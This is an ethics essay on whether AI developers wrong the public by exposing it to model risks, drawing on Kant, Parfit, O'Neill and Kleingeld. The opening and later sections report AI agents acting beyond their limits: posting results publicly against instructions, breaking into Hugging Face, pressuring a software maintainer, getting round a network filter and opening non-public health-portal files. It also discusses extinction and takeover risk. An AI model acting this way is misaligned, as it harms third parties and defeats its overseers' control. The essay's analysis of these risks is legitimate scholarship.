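During an internal evaluation, OpenAI told a model to post its results only inside the company, but the model also posted them to a public site. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other people in an open contest had already copied the model's method. OpenAI paused internal use of the model because of incidents like this, built new tests from its failures and later restored limited access. In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an agent pressured a real person who maintains open-source software.

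One way to tell whether the testers used these outsiders is to ask whether the tests would have served their purpose just as well without them. An evaluation at OpenAI did not need Hugging Face as a victim, and would have gone better if the agents had found nobody to attack. Hugging Face therefore resembles the civilians near the bomber's target. OpenAI endangered it and the agents harmed it, but OpenAI didn't use it. OpenAI may learn a great deal from the break-in, but that would be benefiting from an accident, not using its victim. The same goes for the contestants, who got a useful method out of the failure.

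Whether the testers used the software maintainer depends on what they intended. If they let the agent contact real people to see how it would treat them, he was a research subject who had not consented, and they used him. If they expected the agent to deal only with simulated people, they endangered him but did not use him. The institute's purpose of protecting the public does not affect this question, because one can use people for a good purpose.

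Suppose the testers now repeat the test without changing anything. They can foresee the next stranger's trouble, but foreseeing it is still different from relying on it. They use the next stranger if they leave the test unchanged because strangers' reactions make good data, but if their reason is that a fix would take a week, they are reckless instead.

The Nuremberg Code does little for the victims of a reckless tester. Its ten rules protect "the experimental subject", meaning the person a researcher enrols, and don't cover someone the experiment injures by accident. That is understandable in a code for doctors, whose experiments seldom affect people outside the hospital. But software can reach strangers over the internet, so van de Poel's wider idea of an experiment on society suits it better.

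### Why extinction cannot be the experiment

The main objection to the argument is that a developer cannot plan to learn from a disaster that kills him along with everyone else. He can use people's reactions to a chatbot because he will be there to study them. So even if he uses the public as test subjects for smaller dangers, the risk of extinction remains a side effect.

The Trinity test of July 1945, the first detonation of a nuclear weapon, illustrates the objection. Beforehand, some physicists at Los Alamos worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought this very unlikely, and three of them looked into it more closely. Häggström quotes their report, which found ignition very unlikely but added that the complexity of the argument "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". The report is dated 1946, after the test,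 but it suggests that the calculations had not settled the matter when the test went ahead.

The Trinity test was an experiment on a bomb. It exposed everyone alive to whatever risk there was, but the public were bystanders to it. The physicists would have learned just as much by setting the bomb off on an empty planet, and they would have learned nothing if the atmosphere had caught fire.

Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. The company wrote in its technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable of" spreading and gathering resources by itself, and that fully describing these risks would take further research. The parallel holds for the decision to go ahead despite an open question, but not for the public's role. OpenAI would have learned very little from releasing GPT-4 on an empty planet, because it wanted to see what people would do with the model.

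Defenders of the argument can reply that developers do learn from smaller harms, such as fraud, bad advice and break-ins, and use what they learn to build their next models. A series of such models may end in one that kills everyone. On this view, the public's exposure to the lesser dangers is a means of reaching the greater one.

This reply shows that developers use some people while developing a dangerous system, but it does not show that they use people by exposing them to the risk of extinction. Someone hurt by an early release can complain that the developer used him. But extinction threatens him in the same way as it threatens a farmer who has never been online and from whom developers learn nothing.

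A developer might also count survival as evidence. If he reasons that the sixth model probably won't kill anyone because the last five didn't, he is relying on people having lived through the earlier risks, which is closer to using their exposure to the risk of catastrophe. This is also bad reasoning, since the sixth model may have abilities that the others lacked. OpenAI itself says that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems".

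The more developers learn about catastrophe from the smaller harms of early release, the better the safety case for releasing systems early, but the more plainly they are using the people who suffer those harms. Arguing that they learn little would weaken the charge of use, but it would also weaken the claim that early release will help to prevent a catastrophe.

### Safeguards that could carry over

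Medical researchers have many duties besides asking for consent, and several of them would make sense for AI. Developers could do all the laboratory tests they can before release, as both the Nuremberg Code and van de Poel require. They could start with a few informed users, publish the failures they find and compensate the people they injure. OpenAI already does some of this. It limited access to its long-running model, monitored the model and paused it when it misbehaved.

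Requiring approval from an independent committee would be a bigger change. OpenAI paused that model and later restored access on its own judgement that the new safeguards were good enough. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, a researcher must satisfy a committee whose members don't depend on the result. Such a committee could ask whether a test might affect strangers and refuse permission until the testers have dealt with that risk, which the strangers can't do themselves. Van de Poel would also require approval from democratically legitimate bodies. OpenAI said in 2023 that everyone affected by AI should have "a significant say" in how it develops, and a committee of experts couldn't give them that.

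Other safeguards fail when the risk is losing control of an AI or human extinction. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a paper on biofuels, observes that the idea of an experiment suggests that people can cancel it or withdraw. The farmer cannot withdraw from a world in which someone has lost control of an AI, and nobody can compensate her after an extinction. Van de Poel also gave up the Nuremberg judges' rule against experiments that researchers expect to kill or disable people, and asked instead for risks to be contained "as far as reasonably possible". That standard is sensible for sunscreen or delivery robots, because survivors can learn from what went wrong. A safeguard against extinction has to work before anyone is exposed, so the most useful ones are prior testing and an independent reviewer with the power to refuse permission.

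## The view that developers who care about people do not use them merely as means

A developer who releases a system to learn from how people react to it does use those people, but he can still deny that he uses them *merely* as means. He may worry about them a great deal and may have gone into AI to help them. Whether this clears him depends on how literally one takes the word "merely".

Derek Parfit took the phrase "merely as a means" literally. His rough definition in *On What Matters* (2011), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that we use someone merely as a means if we use her and also think of her only as a tool, "someone whose well-being and moral claims we ignore", so that we would do to her whatever best served our aims.

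Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, illustrates the idea with two scientists who experiment on animals. One picks whatever method gives the best data, however much it hurts the animals. The other uses only painless methods, although she knows they work less well. Both use the animals, but only the first uses them merely as means. Parfit makes a similar point about bandits who held up his mother's boat on a Chinese river in the 1930s. Their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, so they let her choose which of her two rings to give up. He thought this restraint was enough to show that they didn't use her merely as a means, even if they were wrong to rob her.

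This test depends partly on what an agent would do in other circumstances. If the first scientist happens to run a painless experiment, she still uses the animals merely as means, because she would hurt them if it were even slightly more convenient. Suppose instead that you can save your life only by destroying a stranger's finger, but you would let yourself be paralysed rather than destroy a second finger. On Parfit's view, you aren't using the stranger merely as a means, even if you never face that choice.

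A tiny amount of concern would be enough to escape the definition, so Parfit added that it is also wrong to *come close* to using someone merely as a means. According to *Parfit and Kant on Treating Persons as Ends (IV)* (2012), a commentary on his book, he arrived at this by considering slave-holding. A slave-owner who now and then spares his slaves some pain gives their well-being some weight, but far too little.

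The American philosopher Robert Audi gives a similar account in terms of motivation. On his account, someone treats a person merely as a means if he acts towards her for instrumental reasons, cares about nothing else in doing so, and isn't disposed to start caring. A tourist who asks a stranger for directions may think of her as a talking map, but he isn't using her merely as a means as long as he would help her if she began to choke. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Means, Ends, and Persons* points out that Audi has to rely on moral judgements to explain what counts as a lack of concern.

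On either account, a developer who lies awake worrying about the people he might kill does not use them merely as means.

### Pauses and pledges as evidence

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and Anthropic says that it develops AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A company can publish a mission statement without giving anything up, so these statements are weak evidence of how the companies regard people. Parfit's test also covers policies, so it can be applied to companies even though it may sound odd to ask how a company regards anyone. What the companies give up for other people's safety is better evidence.

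OpenAI has given up a fair amount. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September an agent in another training run got round a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that involved tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

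These decisions presumably cost OpenAI money and gave its rivals time to catch up, so they count against the idea that it ignores people's well-being. But a company whose agents have just broken into another firm also has legal and commercial reasons to pause, just as the first scientist might choose a painless method because it was convenient. *Parfit and Kant on Treating Persons as Ends (IV)* adds that somebody can be using a person merely as a means now even if he would make a sacrifice for her.

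Anthropic's record is harder to interpret. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the dangers of its models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Yet Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

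Anthropic's defenders can say that a pause helps nobody if a less careful rival builds the same system a few months later. If that is why Anthropic dropped the pledge, then on Parfit's view it may still not be using people merely as means. It would be like the person who would accept paralysis to spare a stranger's second finger but never has the chance. But any company can say it would stop if stopping helped. In the old pledge, Anthropic stated in advance when it would stop, so outsiders could check whether it kept its word. The new policy relies on published safety plans and risk reports, which outsiders can also check, but they are not promises to stop.

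The policy also raises Parfit's second worry. A company that would pause only when it is well ahead gives people's safety some weight, but perhaps too little. Parfit doesn't say how much weight is enough, and it's hard to see how he could without first saying what risks a developer may impose.

Some developers may think that sharing the danger proves their concern, since they would die too if AI killed everyone, but their deaths would spare nobody. In one of Parfit's cases, you can stop a nuclear power station from killing a million people only by killing one innocent person. He says that you don't use her merely as a means if you would have killed yourself instead had that been possible. Unlike the developers, you would then be giving up your life to spare someone else's.

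### The charge against utilitarian staff

*Suicidal Compassion*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers on 9 September 2026, makes a much harsher charge about attitudes inside the companies. It claims that many people who work on AI are total utilitarians, or lean that way. Total utilitarians think we should maximize the total well-being of all beings that can feel. If AIs could feel, and could get far more happiness than people from the same resources, this theory might recommend giving everything to the AIs.

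The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction, but argues that some might accept a *risk* of extinction for the sake of an enormous amount of AI happiness. In its example, the public votes to keep humans in charge, and utilitarians who think this a serious mistake release AIs capable of taking over.

This is a polemic, and its evidence is thin. It cites one researcher's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior to us. It also lists marriages and shared houses among people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, but such ties are poor evidence of a person's moral theory. Several of the philosophers it quotes do not work at frontier developers. Coxon and Hubinger, who have worked at them, talk about extinction as a disaster,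 not as an acceptable trade-off.

Even if the charge is true of somebody, it doesn't follow that he regards people as mere tools, because a total utilitarian counts everyone's well-being. The philosopher Allan Gibbard raises this point in his London Review of Books review of Parfit's *On What Matters*, where he discusses a surgeon who kills a young man for his organs. The surgeon could say that she treated the young man as an end, because she weighed his good along with everyone else's.

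Parfit's definition also mentions moral claims, and one could object that the surgeon ignores the young man's claim not to be killed. She could answer that she considered his claim but found that the claims of five other people outweighed it. A developer who gambled with humanity for the sake of happy machines could give the same answer. If that answer shows that he does not use anyone merely as a means, the literal reading of "merely" rules out very little.

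### A borrower who cares about the lender

Kant's own example of a man who borrows money on a false promise raises the same doubt. Suppose the man has some concern for the lender. He would never hurt the lender's family, and he wouldn't ask for the loan if losing the money would bankrupt the lender. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, Parfit's and Audi's accounts then seem to imply that he doesn't use the lender merely as a means. Kant says that he does, without considering whether he cares about the lender.

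This borrower might still violate Parfit's stricter principle, if cheating someone gives too little weight to that person's claims. But then we can't say whether the borrower came close to using the lender merely as a means until we know what the lender is entitled to, which we can't learn from the borrower's feelings.

On Kleingeld's reading of Kant, an agent must, as a matter of principle, make his use of a person conditional on that person's consent, and concern for the person is no substitute. Kant's formula doesn't allow us to trick an egoist into giving to a good cause, even if he ought to give. A slave master who lets his slaves rest during the hottest part of the day gives them something they want, but he still uses them merely as means, because whether they rest is entirely up to him.

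Unlike slaves, OpenAI's customers can close their accounts. But its pauses resemble the slaves' rest in that OpenAI decided when to stop and will decide when to start again. It said it would resume training once *it* was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). A company can pause out of real concern for the people it uses without giving them a say. On Kleingeld's reading, such a pause doesn't answer the charge that the company uses them merely as means.

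Defenders of the literal reading may share the complaint in *Tendentious Terminology in Ethics*, which Philosophy News reposted from the blog Philosophy, et cetera, that Kantians redefine "mere means" as something like acting on someone without consent, and then accuse their opponents of something that nobody defends. The complaint is fair against anyone who uses the phrase only to win an argument, but less fair to Kleingeld, who bases her reading on Kant's texts, including a student's record of his lectures in which he says that a hired servant "must also will it". If the charge is that developers break *Kant's* rule, we need to know what Kant meant. Still, in ordinary English it sounds wrong to say that an anguished engineer sees the public as mere tools.

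### What a good mission can excuse

Parfit can accept that the kindly borrower acts wrongly, because he separates an agent's attitude from the wrongness of the act. He imagines a gangster who regards the person selling him coffee much as he regards a vending machine. The gangster would rob her if it were worth the trouble, just as he would smash the machine, but it isn't, so he pays. On Parfit's definition, he treats the coffee seller merely as a means, and his attitude is wrong, but he does nothing wrong by buying coffee.

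To allow for such cases, Parfit later limited the principle to acts that are also likely to harm the person. *Parfit's Mere Means Principles* (2013) objects that this revision also fails. Suppose a woman agrees to suffer a small harm to spare her child a much greater one, and an egoist inflicts the small harm for reasons of his own. He does the right thing for a bad reason, but his act is wrong under the revised principle. In his 2002 lectures, Parfit had dealt with a similar case by applying the ban on mere means only to attitudes. To judge whether a harmful act was permissible, he asked whether the harm was necessary for some good aim and not too great in proportion to it.

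Kantians mostly accept the verdict on the gangster but explain it differently. *Parfit and Kant on Treating Persons as Ends (IV)* says the case shows only that his act has no moral worth. Kleingeld compares him to Kant's shopkeeper, who charges children the proper price out of self-interest, and to a man who revives an unconscious jogger only to become famous. Both have bad reasons for doing what duty requires.

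So both sides agree that a bad attitude doesn't make an otherwise permissible act wrong, and it would be strange if a good attitude could make a wrong act permissible. Suppose two developers train the same model with the same safeguards. One hopes to cure diseases and dreads the risk, while the other wants to get rich and never thinks about it. A farmer who has never been online faces the same danger from both. We would think less of the second developer, but if he ought to stop, the first ought to stop too.

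Kleingeld (2024), in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, takes a similar view of acts that one can perform only by using somebody merely as a means, such as taking a healthy person's organs without asking. Duty forbids such acts, whether the surgeon acts on a utilitarian principle or for money. She also considers a mine owner whose runoff poisons a neighbour's well. If he deliberately dumps chemicals there because it is convenient, he uses the neighbour merely as a means. If he is indifferent and never checks, he doesn't use her, but he still fails to treat her as an end. The same goes for someone who speeds for fun. Kleingeld says that Kant's formula forbids such conduct too, with no latitude.

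A good mission helps distinguish a developer from someone who speeds for fun. Kleingeld condemns the speeding because nobody could do it on an acceptable principle, whereas one can build AI in order to cure diseases. The developer may be more like an ambulance driver. But an ambulance driver is justified in speeding because she has a patient in the back, not because of how she feels about him, and she still has to slow down at crossings. Similarly, a developer would have to show that the benefits of his work are large enough to justify the danger and that he cannot get them more safely, and his sincerity doesn't establish either.

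Sincerity matters more when we ask how much to blame a developer. If he took every precaution he could think of and missed a danger that nobody had foreseen, his good intentions would count heavily in his favour. They count for less if he has publicly put the risk of catastrophe at one in ten, because he can't then claim he didn't foresee it.

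## The view that exposure is wrong because people cannot refuse it

A developer who cares about the people he endangers might still give them no chance to refuse. Onora O'Neill thinks denying people that chance is wrong in itself. On her reading of Kant, we must not treat people in ways they cannot possibly consent to, and they can consent only to what they could have stopped by refusing. She wasn't writing about AI, so applying her test to it is a reconstruction.

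### Stopping an act by refusing it

O'Neill set out the test in a 1985 essay, reprinted as *Between consenting adults* in her book *Constructions of Reason* (1990). She wrote that people can genuinely dissent only if they can "avert or modify the action by withholding consent and collaboration" (quoted in Fahmy 2022, *Never Merely as a Means*). Deception and coercion both take this ability away.

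The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples of people who cannot refuse. In the first, a dishonest repairer tricks a customer into authorising an expensive repair to her fridge. She agrees to the repair, but she can't refuse to be cheated because she doesn't know it is happening. In the second, a mugger with a gun hides nothing from his victim, but she can't refuse either, because he will take her money whatever she says.

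The words "or modify" seem to let some coercion pass the test. Suppose the victim offers half her money and the mugger accepts. She has modified what he does to her, but she still couldn't refuse to be robbed. According to the encyclopedia's notes, it is doubtful that O'Neill would count this as a chance to dissent, since she says elsewhere that coercion always rules dissent out. It seems better to ask only whether a refusal would stop the act.

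Asking people for consent and then ignoring their answer doesn't satisfy the test. Japa Pallikkathayil reads the test so weakly that a murderer could pass it by asking permission to shoot, hearing "no" and shooting anyway. But Kahn (2014), in *Defending the possible consent interpretation from actual attacks*, points out that O'Neill had already ruled this out. O'Neill wrote that someone who "presses on in the face of actively expressed dissent" leaves no genuine possibility of refusing.

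Christine Korsgaard reached a similar test in *The Right to Lie* (1986), an essay about whether one may lie to a murderer. She says people can assent to something only if they have "knowledge of what is going on and some power over the proceedings". She imagines a lender who sees through a false promise but hands over the money anyway. He has made a gift or pretended to be fooled, but he hasn't accepted the false promise. Her test is to suppose that the other person knew what you were trying to do and could stop you. If you could not then be doing the same thing, your act depends on her ignorance or powerlessness, and you are treating her as a mere means.

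Unlike making a false promise, training a dangerous model would still be possible if the public knew everything and had the power to shut it down. But a company could not train the model *whatever people say* if the public had that power. So the result of Korsgaard's test depends largely on whether the developer is simply training the model or is training it whatever people say.

A developer might say that he would stop if people objected. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* discusses a case that seems to help him. A passenger hails a cab without knowing that someone has hypnotised the driver into accepting every request. The passenger does nothing wrong, provided he would have looked for another cab if the driver had objected. O'Neill and Korsgaard both test the principle the agent acts on, not the other person's actual state, so the passenger passes. But the passenger doesn't know that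 the driver can't refuse, whereas the developer knows that a farmer who has never been online can't refuse his next training run. If he does nothing about that, it's hard to believe that her refusal would matter to him.

### What people are not told

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September.

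In June OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done, so it wasn't deceiving anyone about it. If nobody at the company meant the agent to open those files, there was no plan for Australians to accept or refuse. But OpenAI had decided to run an agent that could do this without the company finding out for weeks. People who depend on the portal could have objected to that decision if anyone had told them about it and given them the means to stop it.

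OpenAI knew from August, but the Australians did not, unless they found out some other way. This lasted between ten days and six weeks. A company needs some time to work out what happened, and if OpenAI spent that time checking its records, the delay may have been reasonable. If it kept quiet so that the portal's operators wouldn't block its agents, it relied on their ignorance, much as the repairer relies on his customer's. On Korsgaard's reading, Kant objects to outright lies and also to withholding something, or emphasising the convenient parts of a story, to get the reaction one wants. Even when a company reports to the government, the public still depends on the government to tell them.

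However, developers publish much that a deceiver would hide. They issue system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what dangers they found. Anthropic has also promised risk reports and outside evaluators, and Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, has said publicly how likely he thinks AI is to kill everyone.

But a system card usually comes out with the finished model, when it is too late to refuse the training. The company also decides what goes into it, and few people could judge whether the tests were good. Wright (2019) argues that possible consent, as Kant understood it, has to be informed, and that people can't be informed without access to some kinds of expert knowledge. Lies that undermine rational trust in that knowledge take away this access. If so, a misleading safety report also harms people who never read it, since they depend on experts who do. Outside evaluators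 could do more for the public than another company document, if they can publish their findings without the company's permission.

Developers often can't explain why their models behave as they do, so they can't disclose the reasons. This doesn't rule out consent, because people can accept or refuse a gamble with unknown odds as long as they know the odds are unknown. Korsgaard says that if you need someone's help, you must put the facts before her. One of the facts here is Hubinger's admission that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for controlling a superintelligence. A developer resembles the dishonest repairer only if he claims to understand more than he does.

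When an AI's makers don't know what it will do, their ignorance limits what people can agree to. Accepting a coding assistant doesn't mean accepting an agent that opens files on a health portal, even if its makers didn't expect that either.

### A danger that nobody can leave

If every developer published everything he knew, and somebody explained it fully and honestly to the farmer, she would be in the position of the mugger's victim, who knows what is happening but can't stop it. She could refuse to buy the product, but she would still die with the customers if the AI killed everyone. Openness would give her the knowledge that Korsgaard requires, but no power over the proceedings.

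The farmer might have a little influence. If she joined a protest and the company delayed its next model by a month, she would have modified what it was doing, just as the victim modified the mugging by bargaining the mugger down to half her money. But the farmer would still have no way to refuse the model itself.

A developer might reply that the farmer's refusal couldn't remove the danger, because his rivals would carry on. That may be true, but O'Neill's test is about what he himself does to her. A mugger can't excuse himself by pointing out that there is another mugger round the corner. If the developer really makes the race safer by taking part, the farmer has a reason to consent, but she still can't refuse.

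Even customers may have less choice than they seem to. O'Neill warns that an apparently free agreement can rest on coercion by somebody else. Her example is prostitution, where a client may use no force but pimps and social exclusion have left the woman with few alternatives. An office worker who will be dismissed unless she uses a chatbot is in a much milder version of this position, though the threat comes from her employer rather than the developer.

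It is unclear what would give everyone enough power to refuse. Korsgaard connects her test to a democratic ideal, in which everyone who contributes to a goal gets a vote on it. She also quotes Kant's remark that each citizen must be free to express "his objections or even his veto", though Kant was describing how reason reaches its verdicts. If each of eight billion people could veto a training run, training would stop, and the same rule would stop most other activities that endanger strangers. A vote would be more practical, but the people who lose it still can't refuse the result. O'Neill's test includes no rule for when a majority may impose a risk on the people who voted against it.

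### Developers who announce the danger

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposed another test for actions that affect other people's rights. A plan is unjust if it would fail unless its author kept it secret, or if admitting to it would inevitably make everyone resist (8:381). One of his examples is a large state that plans to take over a smaller neighbour. If it announced this in advance, the small states would unite against it.

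This test works quite well on secrecy about incidents. A company could hardly announce that it will disclose break-ins only when it suits the company, because anyone running a sensitive website would then block its agents. It could, however, publicly commit to disclosing them as soon as it has checked the facts.

Kant's test works less well on the gamble itself. Dario Amodei has warned publicly that things could go "really, really badly", and his company still trains and sells models. Announcing the danger hasn't stopped the plan, so a developer might claim to pass the test.

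Kant argued that being able to publish a plan doesn't prove that the plan is just, since someone who is powerful enough doesn't need to hide what he is going to do (8:385). A mugger, for example, can announce his plan. AI companies may be frank because they have nothing to be ashamed of, or because nobody is in a position to stop them.

A critic could also deny that the companies have really made the danger public. If most people assume that the warnings are marketing, as Wendy Hall suspects some are, they have heard the warnings without believing them. The gamble might still depend on people not taking the danger seriously, and it would fail Kant's test if everyone would resist once they did. But nobody knows how people would react, and some might welcome the gamble.

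Passing the publicity test doesn't even show that an act is free of deception. In Korsgaard's example, a murderer comes to your door looking for your friend and hides what he wants. Even if you had announced publicly that you lie to murderers, your lie would still deceive him, because he thinks you don't know that he is one. Korsgaard thinks this lie is permissible.

### Joggers, surprise parties and police officers

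Philosophers have found many cases in which someone acts well even though the other person can't refuse. For example, a passer-by gives cardiopulmonary resuscitation to a jogger who has collapsed and is unconscious. If giving someone medical treatment counts as using him, O'Neill's test seems to imply that the passer-by uses the jogger merely as a means, which almost nobody would accept.

The test could be limited to cases in which the agent herself made refusal impossible. This clears the passer-by, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it also clears a man who sexually assaults someone whom a stranger has drugged. It also still condemns some harmless lies. For example, you might lie to your sister-in-law, who can't keep a secret, so that your wife's birthday party stays a surprise. In a case of Parfit's, a criminal will kill a witness unless she tells him something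 false. She lies badly, so you deceive her first, and she repeats the falsehood because she believes it. Neither woman can refuse to play her part, but it's hard to see what complaint either would have.

O'Neill answers the surprise party objection by testing only the fundamental principle behind an action, not each step in carrying it out. She says that the jokes and surprises of friendship "do not count as deceptions". Kahn admits that some readers may find this sophistical. A developer could also use this reasoning to easily justify exposing the farmer, by saying that his fundamental principle is to cure diseases and that the exposure is only a step.

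We can close this loophole by asking what the agent would do if the other person found out and objected. A decent husband would call off the party if he learned his wife hated surprises. A developer who would carry on after the farmer objected acts on the principle of going ahead *whether or not she agrees*, and O'Neill's remark about pressing on despite dissent applies to him.

Pallikkathayil's main criticism is that if the test forbids all force, it can't be what Kant meant and would be a bad principle anyway. Kant allows people to use force to defend themselves where there is no state and to make others join them in forming one, and he allows officials to use it to enforce laws and punish criminals. The people subjected to this force can't stop it by refusing. Kahn replies on O'Neill's behalf that some force helps create the conditions in which people can consent at all. Without police,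 for example, muggers would leave us with far fewer genuine choices.

Korsgaard answers differently, by treating the formula of humanity as an ideal for a world in which everyone behaves well. She accepts that it forbids every lie and every use of force, but thinks we need further principles for dealing with people who behave badly. These principles allow you to lie to the murderer, because he has deceived you and so put himself in what she calls "a morally unprotected position".

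Developers who feel trapped in a race may find Korsgaard's argument attractive, because their world is not ideal. The argument might allow a developer to mislead a rival who was trying to steal his model. But the farmer hasn't deceived or threatened anyone, and the argument doesn't permit a developer to endanger bystanders just because his rivals are reckless.

Pallikkathayil also denies that the test works in an ideal world. Suppose you look out of your window to see whether people are wearing coats, and a man outside signals to you to stop. She thinks you may keep looking. Kahn replies that the test would at most require you to stop looking at that man, and that having a right to look doesn't make it decent, as when someone stares at a disfigured stranger. Kahn is right about staring, but if you only want to know how cold it is, the man's objection doesn't seem to carry much weight, so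 overriding a refusal can't always be wrong.

Fahmy has a good explanation of why refusal matters in some cases and not in others. Another person can release us from some duties, such as the duty to leave her property alone, and her consent matters when we would otherwise break one of these duties. A police officer making a lawful arrest owes the suspect no such duty, so the suspect's refusal doesn't count. The drawback is that we must know our duties before we can apply the test.

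This isn't a serious drawback in the case of AI, because we already accept a duty not to put a stranger's life at serious risk, and people do release others from that duty. A test pilot, for instance, lets engineers put her in a plane that may crash. So it matters whether the farmer can refuse. The farmer's case also differs from the jogger's, because the jogger will die within minutes unless somebody acts without asking him, whereas AI developers have had years to ask the public.

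The possible-consent test, then, rules out too much if it is an absolute ban. It is more plausible if we limit it to serious risks that the person in danger is entitled to accept or refuse. The farmer can't refuse the planes that fly over her house either, but few people think the airlines wrong her, presumably because the risk is tiny. O'Neill's test doesn't include a threshold for how large a risk has to be before people must be able to refuse it, though one chance in ten of killing everybody is surely large enough.

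### People whom the developer does not use

In the encyclopedia's version of O'Neill's condition, an agent uses someone merely as a means if that person cannot consent to being used. A developer who endangers the farmer as a side effect isn't using her, so this version doesn't protect her. Korsgaard's test doesn't clearly protect her either, because it mainly concerns people whose decisions and actions an agent needs, and nobody needs anything from the farmer.

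O'Neill's own wording is wider. In the passage that Fahmy quotes, "those closely involved in or affected by a proposal" must be able to dissent. A proposal closely affects anyone it may kill, even someone who contributes nothing. But O'Neill is explaining what it is to treat people as mere means, and it sounds odd to call the farmer a means to anything.

It makes more sense to base the farmer's complaint on Kant's other command, to treat people always also as ends. O'Neill distinguishes the two, writing in the summary of *Between consenting adults* that "merely not to be used is not enough for being treated as a person". Kahn objects that acting in ways to which people could consent falls well short of treating them as ends, which also involves helping them. He is right that possible consent isn't enough, but it may still be necessary, at least when someone's life is at stake, because a person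 who can set her own ends has an obvious interest in deciding whether to risk losing all of them.

This view goes beyond anything Kant wrote. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* argues that he did not mean his ban as a rule about consent, since he thought that people could use themselves merely as means, and that a servile person could agree to be used that way by others. A developer could therefore get everyone's consent and still break Kant's rule, but it doesn't follow that the developer may put people's lives at serious risk when they cannot refuse.

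## The view that people must actually agree to the risk

Suppose a developer wrote to every household on Earth, described his next model honestly and promised to cancel it if anyone objected within a month. A farmer puts the letter in a drawer and forgets about it. The developer has arguably met O'Neill's condition of possible consent, because the farmer could have stopped the model. But she hasn't agreed to anything, and on a stricter view he needs her to say yes.

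### Kleingeld's definition

Kleingeld gives the strictest reading of Kant along these lines. On her definition, an agent uses another person merely as a means if and only if he uses her as a means to his own ends without, as a matter of moral principle, making this use conditional on her genuine, actual consent to being used in that particular way for that end.

Kleingeld's textual argument starts from the order of Kant's sentences about the false promise. Kant first says that the borrower wants to use the lender without the lender sharing the borrower's end, which means that the lender does not agree. He then adds that the lender "cannot possibly" agree. Korsgaard and O'Neill build their tests on the second sentence, but Kleingeld thinks it merely explains that the lender does not agree because the borrower has deceived him.

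She finds support elsewhere in Kant. His remark that a hired servant "must also will it" comes from lectures he gave while he was writing the *Groundwork*. In the later *Metaphysics of Morals*, he says that an employer needs a contract with his servants, who may end it, and that a loan requires both parties to declare their will. These texts also suggest that endorsing someone's principles isn't enough. An applicant may wholeheartedly approve of an employer's policy of offering fair terms and still prefer a job elsewhere, and the employer can't put her to work just because she approves of it.

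A developer can't rely on the consent of his most enthusiastic customers either. Kleingeld imagines a genocidal dictator who picks prisoners for dangerous medical experiments. One prisoner, a committed utilitarian, sincerely consents because the results will help so many people. Kleingeld concludes that the dictator still uses him merely as a means, just like the others, because she would have used him anyway. By the same reasoning, a developer who would go on testing unfinished models on his customers whatever they said uses even the enthusiastic ones merely as means.

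Genuine consent also requires that the person is competent and knows what end she is serving and how. Someone who clicks "I agree" to use a chatbot may not know that the company will study her conversations to learn how its models misbehave. Kleingeld leaves open whether consent to a general policy covers each application of it, which matters when a company keeps replacing the model its customers signed up for.

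But the farmer isn't a customer, and Kleingeld's definition applies only to people the agent uses. If the developer endangers the farmer as a side effect, he needs her consent only if he owes her some other duty that she could release him from.

### Duties that consent can lift

Fahmy takes her account of such duties from the legal theorist Victor Tadros, who calls them consent-sensitive. The duty not to hit you is one of them, since you waive it by agreeing to a boxing match.

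Fahmy thinks the false promise happens to involve a consent-sensitive duty, and Kant's readers have wrongly generalized from this one example. On her definition, I use you merely as a means if I use you as a means and thereby violate a duty I owe you, *whether or not* your consent could have released me from it. She also argues that Kleingeld's account of use is too narrow. A thief may take a shopping bag from an unlocked car without its owner playing any part in his reasoning, yet Kant counts attacks on property as using people merely as means. Kleingeld might reply that Kant extends the requirement of actual consent to the use of another person's property, but her definition doesn't include this.

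Some duties hold even when the people affected consent. Fahmy argues that I may not kill you for an optional purpose of mine even if you agree, because on Kant's view you would wrong yourself by killing yourself for such a purpose. If she is right, a company seeking a better chatbot may not build a machine that is certain to kill everyone, even if everyone votes to allow it.

*Risking* someone's life seems different, as the test pilot's case suggests, at least when the purpose is serious. The case for asking the farmer therefore rests on the duty not to put a stranger's life at serious risk, not on the ban on mere use. This is a reconstruction, as neither Fahmy nor Kleingeld is writing about AI.

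### Jumping the bridge

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, makes a similar demand without relying on Kant. He asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives as a drawbridge starts to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would say no.

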